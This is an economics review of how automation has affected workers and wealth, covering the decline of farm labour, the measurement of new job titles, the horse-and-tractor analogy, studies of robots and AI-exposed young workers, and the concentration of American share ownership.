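Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and about 2% in 2000, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Carolyn Dimitri, Anne Effland and Neilson Conklin, 2005). The number of people living on farms fell from about 30 million in 1940 to under 10 million in 1970. The rest of the economy absorbed most of those who left, and average incomes rose strongly over the same period.

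Much of the decline in farm employment happened without any farmer switching jobs. In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* (2022), Tommaso Porzio, Federico Rossi and Gabriella Santangelo attribute nearly half of the worldwide decline in the twentieth century to new generations, who were less likely than their elders to go into farming. They think schooling was a large part of the reason. An older farmer with little education could stay on the land while the children trained for something else.

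It is also unclear how many of those who left had lost their work to a machine and how many had left for a better-paid job, which would put them in a very different position. In *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, Peterson and Kislev (1986) attributed most of the decline in hand-picking of American cotton to rising wages in other industries, and a smaller part to cheaper machines. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a US Department of Agriculture report (Csorba, 1959), likewise noted that jobs elsewhere had sped up the merging of small farms.

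Some of those who moved gained within their own lifetimes. In *Selection and Economic Gains in the Great Migration of African Americans*, William Collins and Marianne Wanamaker (2014) matched the census records of more than 5,000 men between 1910 and 1930. Those who left the South gained a great deal, even after accounting for more capable men being more likely to leave.

The children of Black families who moved north in the larger wave of 1940 to 1970, when machines were taking over the cotton harvest, were less fortunate than the children of earlier migrants. Ellora Derenoncourt's *Can You Move to Opportunity?* (2022) finds that northern cities responded to the new arrivals in ways that reduced the benefit of growing up there. It estimates that this explains 27% of the present gap in upward mobility between Black and white children in the North. So it is not a general rule that parents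 bear the costs of such a change and their children receive the gains.

Many others stayed poor for a long time. In 1967 a presidential commission on rural poverty counted about 14 million poor people in rural America, and its report, *The People Left Behind*, argued that many migrants had merely exchanged a rural slum for an urban one. Most people who had farmed with mules in the 1930s were dead or retired by the time average farm household incomes caught up with those of other households, which *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* (Gardner, 2002) places towards the end of the century.

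Most of this evidence compares generations, regions or groups without singling out people who lost a job to a machine. It shows that the farm population as a whole was not permanently excluded, but provides much less information about the hardest-hit workers.

### How much work is new

New kinds of jobs provide some of the work that displaced workers and their children need. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in the 1940 census lists. The proportion was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

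Autor and his co-authors used an index that the US Census Bureau keeps for its own staff. People describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks match each description to one of roughly 35,000 listed titles. When clerks keep finding a description that fits none of them, managers may add a new title. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. The researchers compared successive editions and removed titles that only reworded old ones.

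A new job title does not always mean a new activity. Waiters who specialised in wine existed long before 2010, but there were too few to justify a separate entry in the index. Jobs created by inventions can also take decades to be listed. Orville and Wilbur Wright both called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in the next one, but "Airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950.

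The 60% figure is probably too high. The index lists job titles but doesn't count the people who hold them, so the researchers assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles in each occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5% of its workers as doing new work. A later paper by the same team, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), used people's own descriptions of their jobs. It found that 18.3% of workers between 2011 and 2023 had titles introduced since 1970, whereas the older method implied about a third.

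If the older method overstated the share since 1940 by the same proportion, the true figure would also be about a third. But the error should be smaller over the longer period, because older job titles have had more time to attract workers. New work therefore accounts for a large part of employment, but perhaps not most of it.

### Whether new work keeps pace with automation

To compare new work with automation, Autor and colleagues matched the text of American patents since 1920 to occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced, and as both if it resembled both. Augmentation here means an invention that makes workers' output better or more varied. An automatic mail-processing machine is automation for mail handlers, while a method for strengthening fingernails is augmentation for nail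 technicians.

New job titles appeared mainly where augmentation was strong, and automation did not produce them. To test for causation, the researchers used surges of breakthrough patents from two decades earlier, which current employment could not have caused. They estimated that 10% more augmentation raised an occupation's employment growth by 0.52 percentage points per decade between 1940 and 1980, and by 0.28 points between 1980 and 2018. The same increase in automation lowered growth by 0.28 points per decade in the earlier period and 0.51 points in the later one.

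This suggests that the balance has moved against workers, as Acemoglu and Restrepo also concluded from industry data. But the automation estimate for 1940 to 1980 is so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero, or as large as in the later period. A simpler comparison, without the breakthrough patents, gives clearer evidence that the balance worsened for workers. Autor and his co-authors think their measures are too new to settle the matter. Their estimates also compare occupations with one another, so they cannot show whether the whole economy created enough new work to replace what it lost.

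The direct counts of workers are less alarming. In 1950, 7.2% of workers had job titles introduced in the previous twenty years, or about 3.6% per decade. The recent figure of 18.3% covers about fifty years, or 3.7% per decade. Autor and colleagues warn against making much of this similarity, because employment in new titles does not build up evenly. Still, the counts show no obvious sign that new work has stopped appearing.

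Who gets new work has clearly changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professions, with a smaller part in low-paid services. Young and highly educated people are the most likely to do new work, even within the same occupation. Work introduced since 2000 pays nearly 5% more than comparable older work, while job titles introduced in the 1970s no longer pay any extra.

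A fifty-year-old machinist whose job disappears is therefore unlikely to get one of the better new jobs. Telephone operators faced a similar problem between 1920 and 1940, when AT&T replaced manual switchboards city by city and local operator employment fell by 50–80% within a decade. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that young women who entered the labour market afterwards were just as likely to find work as before, much of it in offices and restaurants. Existing operators were more likely to end up in lower-paid jobs or out of work.

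### The horse

The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief thought these recoveries might not continue. In a passage reprinted by Fabius Maximus (2015), he predicted that human labour would lose its importance in production, as horses had lost theirs to tractors. More recently, Garicano (2025) opens *The Economics of Superabundant AI* by asking when humans become horses. Tabarrok (2025) reports in *What About The Horses?* that the horse comparison was one of the most common objections to his argument that advanced AI would not make human labour worthless.

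According to Csorba, American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of about 87% from 1920. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026).

Horses had survived earlier machines very well. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, describes how railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horse employment collapsed only when engines became small and versatile enough to do nearly everything a horse did.

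The same essay explains why comparative advantage did not protect horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is a ton carried for a mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles, so the horse is still useful. The farmer will keep it only if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns more than the horse costs to keep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but that was not enough to keep horses in work. Comparative advantage likewise guarantees that people can do something useful, but not that it will pay enough to live on.

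People are otherwise much better placed than horses, which could pull and carry but could not learn to keep accounts or repair tractors. People have moved into thousands of new occupations. This adaptability is the best reason to reject the comparison with horses for past and present automation, but it would not protect workers under full automation, because machines could do the new jobs too.

Unlike horses, people can also own things. A horse depended entirely on how useful its work was to its owner, but someone with shares in a tractor company gains when tractors replace labour.

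If wages disappeared, the owners of machines could spend the money themselves or invest it in more machines. Firms could therefore still have buyers after replacing every worker, contrary to another common argument, which is that firms need workers as customers in a way they never needed horses. Without wages, workers could support demand only if they received money from another source, such as assets or government payments.

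Leontief thought politics was the crucial difference between workers and horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), he wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and supplement workers' incomes. Shorter hours had absorbed much of the labour saved by earlier mechanisation, as the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. After that it hardly changed, and Leontief feared that involuntary unemployment would replace extra leisure.

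Horses also differ from people in that farmers could reduce their number by breeding fewer and selling the rest for slaughter. By 1956 about half of the horses leaving farms became animal food. A human population does not shrink when demand for its labour falls. This difference does not favour people, because those whose work is no longer worth their upkeep still need an income, and the question of who pays for it is much harder to avoid.

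Leontief's fears have not come true so far. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since. But horses would also have seemed safe in 1900, because they had more work than before the canals and railways were built. Leontief wrote in 1982 that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because machines were beginning to take over mental as well as physical work (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016).

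British mills still needed people to tend the machines, and former farm workers moved to factories and offices that also needed workers. In each case, wages recovered while there was plenty of valuable work that only people could do. If machines could take on each new task as soon as it appeared, new kinds of work would not create jobs for people, and there is no historical example of what happens to wages under those conditions.

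## Studies of workers and regions hit by automation

Economists study how automation affects people by comparing workers or places that new machines affected heavily with similar ones that they affected less. Most people who lose their jobs find others, but many earn less for decades, and some never work again. The evidence on AI mainly concerns young people, because employers have been hiring fewer of them in the occupations where AI is most useful. Researchers disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

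### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They had no record of where companies installed robots, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. If car makers across the country bought many robots, an area that had built many cars before the robots arrived counted as highly exposed. American industries might have bought robots because they were already in trouble. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo used only the growth in robots that also appeared in the same industries in five European countries.

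Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the employed share of an area's population by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with less exposed areas. That is a loss of about six jobs per robot. Gains elsewhere offset part of this loss, because robots make goods such as cars cheaper, which leaves customers in other areas with more money to spend. Using a model of trade between areas to account for these gains, they estimated national effects about half as large, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%. They estimated that robots had reduced US employment by about 400,000 jobs in total, or roughly 0.3%.

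European studies found smaller or opposite effects. *Robots at Work* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 rich countries between 1993 and 2007. Robots raised productivity and did not significantly reduce the total amount of work, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to Germany, which had far more robots per worker. Robots eliminated factory jobs, but growth in service jobs fully made up for the loss.

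German factory workers whose industries installed robots were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role. Factories adjusted by hiring fewer young people. Germany's strong unions and works councils may explain why employers kept their existing staff, but the comparison with the United States is not enough to establish this.

An average can also hide large losses for one group. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019), Anders Humlum estimated that robots had raised average real wages in Denmark by slightly under 1% but lowered those of factory production workers by about 5%.

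### Automation and the American wage structure

Robots are only a small part of automation. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) tried to measure the effects of all automation since 1980. They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race and country of birth, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over. If labour's share of income had fallen sharply in an industry, they attributed the fall to automation and assigned that loss to the groups that did the industry's routine jobs.

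When a group of workers lost 10% of its tasks, its wages fell by about 16% relative to those of a group that lost none. Differences in task loss accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in relative wages between 1980 and 2016. Men without a college education, many of whom had done routine factory work, were among those who lost most.

As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier work, the falls in labour's share that they attribute to automation could partly reflect market power or weaker unions. They found a similar relationship after adjusting for both, and similar results using direct data on robots, specialised machinery and software. These checks make it unlikely that the relationship is entirely due to something other than automation, but the 50–70% estimate may still be too high.

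Lawrence Mishel (2022) rejects the explanation more fully in *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression or wage inequality*. He notes that the pay gap between graduates and other workers has grown little since the mid-1990s, while pay at the very top has pulled far ahead. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare the average wages of large groups, so their figure does not cover the rise in top pay. On their estimate, automation therefore explains much less than 50–70% of all wage inequality.

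The fall in relative wages has also been partly reversed. Low-paid workers' wages rose fastest after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew (2023) estimated in *The Unexpected Compression* that this undid about a third of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high and low wages.

### What happens to people who lose their jobs

A group's average wage can recover while the people who lost their jobs remain worse off, so researchers have to follow the same individuals for years to find out. Feigenbaum and Gross did this for the telephone operators whom AT&T replaced with mechanical switching. Women usually changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used online family trees to find the same women in successive censuses. They compared operators in cities where AT&T had installed mechanical switching with those in cities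 that still had manual exchanges. Existing operators in the cities with mechanical switching were still worse off ten years later.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, by James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and colleagues, follows workers at Dutch firms that suddenly spent much more than usual on automation between 2000 and 2016. Over the next five years, the average employee lost a total of roughly a tenth of one year's earnings, mainly through time out of work. The average loss was modest because most employees kept their jobs. Older workers lost more, and benefits replaced only part of the lost earnings.

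There are many more studies of mass layoffs. A company that closes a plant or dismisses much of its workforce at once cannot be picking out only its worst workers, so researchers can more fairly compare the people who lost their jobs with similar people elsewhere. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) studied people in Pennsylvania who had been with their employer for at least six years. Five or six years after losing their jobs, they were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

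Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) used social security records to follow American men for twenty years in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over that period if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. The difference matters for AI because workers who lose their jobs at the same time as many others will have a harder time finding new ones.

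Most of these people did work again. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury, 2020) examined people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Their earnings stayed low mainly because their new jobs paid less per hour. More than half of the fall in hourly pay came from losing a job that suited them particularly well. In exceptional cases the harm goes beyond pay. Daniel Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found in *Job Displacement and Mortality* that the death rate of long-serving male workers rose by 50–100% in the year after a layoff and was still 10–15% higher twenty years later.

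Layoffs have many causes besides automation, but technology seems to make their effects worse. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska (2023) used online job advertisements to measure how quickly employers' skill requirements had changed in each occupation. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the skills now required in their old occupation often had to move to a lower-paid occupation.

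The size of the loss also depends on the country. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Antoine Bertheau, Edoardo Acabbi, Cristina Barceló and colleagues, 2023) used the same method to measure the loss in seven European countries. Workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost a share of their earnings about three times as large as workers in Denmark and Sweden did.

Some layoff studies can measure lower pay but not exclusion from work, because they cover only people who kept earning something. Jacobson and his co-authors, for example, left out anyone who had no wages for a whole year. Danny Yagan's *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (2019) avoids this problem by using tax records to follow people wherever they moved. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in their home area between 2007 and 2009, people were over 0.3 percentage points less likely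 to have a job in 2015. By then unemployment had largely returned to normal, so part of the damage had outlasted the recession. Yagan studied a recession rather than automation, but his results are some of the clearest evidence that a temporary shock can keep people out of work for years.

Employment in a region can recover even if the workers who lost their jobs do not. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn, Gordon Hanson and colleagues, 2025) examines American areas that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports. Total employment in those areas more than recovered after 2010, but mostly because young adults and immigrants took jobs in services. Few former factory workers moved into the new jobs.

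### Whether the losses pass to children

A permanent underclass would require the children of displaced workers to be excluded as well. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Philip Oreopoulos, Marianne Page and Ann Huff Stevens, 2008) compared Canadian men whose fathers had lost their jobs when a firm closed with men whose fathers had not. The sons of displaced workers earned about 9% less as adults and were more likely to receive welfare payments. Sons from the poorest families accounted for most of the difference.

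Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. Nathaniel Hilger's *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* (2016) uses 7 million American fathers' layoffs to compare children whose fathers lost a job before the children reached college age with those whose fathers lost one afterwards. The layoffs greatly reduced family income but only slightly reduced the children's college attendance and early earnings. Hilger thinks studies of firm closures find larger effects because workers at failing firms already differ from other workers. *Job Losses and Child Outcomes* (2008), by Espen Bratberg, Øivind Anti Nilsen and Kjell Vaage, found no significant effect on children's earnings in Norway.

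Job loss therefore does lasting harm to many workers but does not usually exclude their children. The children in these studies grew up in economies that still needed workers, so the results provide little evidence about a future in which employers need hardly anyone.

### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

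Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of all ages rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

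The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Basic pay barely changed, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used Anthropic's AI model Claude to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising where people mainly used Claude to help with their own work.

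These patterns are what one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, but there are reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ many more graduates. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 to 9 percentage points. In another sample of firms it shrinks to 6 points, which could be due to chance.
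- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations grew unusually fast in 2020 and then lost ground. Of the roughly 30-point fall since the 2020 peak, about 13 points only reversed the earlier boom.
- **The sample.** ADP's customers are larger than average firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance.

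Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. They note that adjusting for education could remove part of the effect they are looking for, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education. The gap has kept widening well after the pandemic boom reversed.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, while it was stable in the less exposed ones. Changes in interest rates may explain up to a quarter of this relative decline.

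The paper finds that hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared. The drop is hard to attribute to AI doing the work, because adoption was slow. Even in mid-2026, only 19.5% of American workplaces used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune (2026). Employers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, or something else may have changed at about the same time.

Other researchers also find that young workers are affected most. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) links exposure to falling employment only among younger Americans, mainly because fewer people are entering work for the first time. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but some signs that hiring of young people has slowed. In Germany,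 the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that employment is stable overall but falling among people starting their careers in exposed occupations.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one.

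This does not necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop has a worse start but is not shut out of work. Employment in the exposed occupation falls without unemployment rising. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

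The hiring slowdown has several rival explanations. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that hiring has slowed across the American economy, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, although young people have lost ground to older workers in AI-related fields. Remote work may also discourage firms from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors still find a large gap after adjusting for remote work, but another research team, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that the adjustment greatly weakened the link with AI.

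The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* tested several explanations together for the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24. It linked about a third of the rise to growing demand for AI skills, according to CIO Dive, but that demand is only an indirect sign that AI is replacing workers.

### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

If AI is causing the decline in junior hiring, the decline should be greatest at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours had changed since before ChatGPT's release for workers who used AI chatbots and workers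 who did not.

By December 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours in Denmark, even for people who used them every day, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell there, as in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average.

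This is the best evidence against the view that AI was already replacing Danish workers in 2024, but the comparison is imperfect because about 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that didn't promote them. The records also end in December 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that even sound findings about one generation of AI could soon be obsolete.

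An American study of 285,000 firms by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. According to a summary by AI World, junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment kept growing. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum identified adopters by their job advertisements for staff to integrate AI. This method probably picks out firms with more ambitious plans than a Danish office that encourages people to use a chatbot, which may explain part of the difference in results.

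More recent French evidence falls between the two. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

Comparing firms that automate with firms that don't can also make automation appear to create jobs when total employment falls. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots hired more people, but their competitors shrank and total employment in their industries fell.

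### The Federal Reserve's assessment

In July 2026, Michael Barr saw little evidence of economy-wide job displacement in the United States, but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain kinds of work (Barr, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, 2026). Barr described one future in which AI reduces inequality and another in which AI increases it, and declined to say which was more likely. In September, Barr said that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market but that governments and businesses should prepare for one, as reported in American Banker (Campbell, *Barr*, 2026).

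Barr's reading of the evidence hardly changed between July and November. In November he still saw "relatively little displacement" but urged the country to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also mentioned signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. He based the warning on how quickly firms might adopt AI, and did not predict that the disruption would happen.

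### What comparisons between groups cannot show

Almost all of these studies measure a gap between two groups, and the same gap is consistent with very different outcomes for the economy as a whole. Suppose an exposed occupation and an unexposed one each begin with 100 jobs:

| What happens | Exposed jobs | Unexposed jobs | Gap | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten exposed workers lose their jobs and nothing else changes | 90 | 100 | 10 | 190 |
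| Five exposed workers move to the other occupation | 95 | 105 | 10 | 200 |
| Fifteen exposed workers lose their jobs and spend less, which costs five jobs elsewhere | 85 | 95 | 10 | 180 |

A researcher who sees only the gap cannot tell these cases apart. The same problem applies to wages. In Jackson and Kanik's model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI lowers the pay of workers it replaces and raises everyone else's, so the pay gap can widen while average pay rises. Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of trade between areas to turn their local robot estimates into a national one, so the national estimate depends on that model's assumptions. The French Treasury concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted AI.

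National totals include everyone, but they cannot isolate the effect of automation because they also reflect interest rates, the business cycle and everything else that changes at the same time. Low unemployment in 2026 rules out mass displacement so far, but it cannot show how many more jobs there would have been without AI.

This method is even less suited to studying full automation. If machines could do every job, workers would have no unexposed occupations to move into, and researchers would have none to use as a comparison.

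## Who owns capital and how long families keep it

American wealth is more concentrated than at any time since the Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates began in 1989. The richest people change considerably from one generation to the next, although their descendants tend to stay richer than average for a long time. Much of the turnover has come from people founding companies or earning high pay, and both routes could close if machines did nearly all work.

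### How concentrated American wealth is

The richest 1% of American households owned 22.5% of household wealth in 1990 (Stateline, *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*) and 32.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). Both figures come from the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts.

| Households, by wealth | Share of wealth | Average wealth, compared with the national average |
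|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 15% | 150 times |
| Rest of the top 1% | 17.5% | 19 times |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 4 times |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 0.7 times |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | 0.05 times |

The bottom half's share was 3.5% in 1989 and peaked at 4.1% in 1992. It fell below 1% after the housing crash because these households held most of their assets in mortgaged homes. It has only partly recovered.

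Rising share prices explain much of the recent growth in wealth at the top. The top 1% own about 51% of all shares and investment funds. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the richest 0.1% hold more than half of their assets in shares and funds, and that their wealth has more than doubled since the end of 2019. If share prices fell by 30% and nothing else changed, the top 1%'s share of wealth would drop from 32.5% to about 30%.

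These quarterly figures are partly extrapolated, because the Federal Reserve surveys the distribution of wealth only every three years and published the second-quarter estimates before the 2025 results. In the 2025 survey, the typical net worth of the richest tenth of families had risen 31% in three years to $3.6 million, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Income inequality fell slightly over the same period. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) shows that median family income rose 7% while the average fell 6%, because families at the top earned less. Wealth and income inequality can therefore move in opposite directions for years.

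The World Inequality Database, which relies more on tax records, has similar figures. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the top 1% of Americans owned about 35% of the country's wealth and the bottom half owned 1.5%. The 2026 edition estimates that the richest tenth of adults worldwide own about three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%.

### Checking the figures in the forecast

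Trammell and Patel base their forecast on five figures about American ownership. Some are out of date, and two were probably too low to begin with.

| Figure | Trammell and Patel | Newer or corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.75 | Probably above 0.8 |
| Gini coefficient of income before redistribution | 0.42 | About 0.5 |
| Gini coefficient of share ownership | Well above 0.9 | Probably still above 0.9 |
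| Families that own no shares | 42% (2022) | 44% (2025) |
| Private firms' part of corporate capital | 19%, up from 8% in 2000 | No better estimate, but part of the rise may reflect higher valuations |

Based on the table of wealth shares, the Gini coefficient for wealth would be 0.75 if every household within each group owned the same amount. Households within each group differ, so the true figure must be higher. A modest Gini of 0.3 within the "next 40%" would alone add 0.035, and estimates from the Federal Reserve's survey are usually above 0.8. Trammell's original figure of 0.83, from a 2023 report by the bank UBS, was probably more accurate than its replacement. Trammell replaced it because UBS had withdrawn the report and the number looked like an error.

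The income Gini of 0.42 is probably too low as well. It is close to the World Bank's estimate for the United States, which counts income after taxes and benefits. The OECD's figure before taxes and benefits is above 0.5, and the Census Bureau's, which includes cash benefits but ignores taxes, has stayed between 0.48 and 0.50 in recent years. On corrected figures, the income Gini would rise from about 0.5 to above 0.8 if all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets. The highest income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

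For shares, Trammell and Patel calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.9 by dividing households into four wealth groups and assuming that everyone within a group owned the same amount. Spreading a group's holdings evenly among its members can only lower the coefficient, so 0.9 is a minimum, although they write that it is not. Newer figures reported by Sherwood News are a little less extreme, with the bottom 90% owning 12.8% of shares and funds. If the bottom half still own about 1%, the minimum is now 0.87, and inequality within the groups probably lifts the real figure above 0.9.

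The proportion of families that own any shares, including through funds and retirement accounts, rose from 53% in 2019 to 58% in 2022 (Beren 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*), then fell to 56% in 2025 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Families that own individual shares hold a median of $30,000 and an average of $524,300, so a few very large portfolios contain most of the money.

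The rise in private ownership from 8% to 19% is the hardest figure to interpret. Trammell and Patel divided the estimated market value of private companies' equity by the total assets of non-financial corporations. This ratio rises when investors value the same private firms more highly, even if those firms own no larger share of the country's machines, buildings and software.

### Pensions, homes and stakes in AI companies

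Retirement accounts are spread far more widely than other shareholdings. In early 2026 the richest 0.1% held 1.2% of the money in defined-contribution plans, such as 401(k) accounts, and the rest of the top 1% held 10.6%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) and *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026). People with these accounts gain when companies become more profitable, but members of traditional pension schemes usually don't, because their employer has promised them a pension set by a fixed formula and keeps any surplus.

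The official accounts leave out Social Security, the American state pension. *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality*, by Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin, values people's future benefits as if they were assets. Counted this way, the benefits made up nearly half the wealth of the bottom 90% in 2019, and the top wealth shares had barely risen in thirty years. This is a serious objection to the usual account of growing concentration, but it is less reassuring about full automation, because nobody can sell a Social Security entitlement or leave it to an heir, and the system gets most of its money from a tax on wages.

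Real estate makes up about half of what the poorest 50% of Americans own. Trammell and Patel argue that an ordinary house is a poor investment for an automated economy, since it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Much of a city house's value comes from being near jobs. They point out that the price of the median American home would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They may be right about location, but their forecast for house prices is much less certain than the fact that poorer households own few shares.

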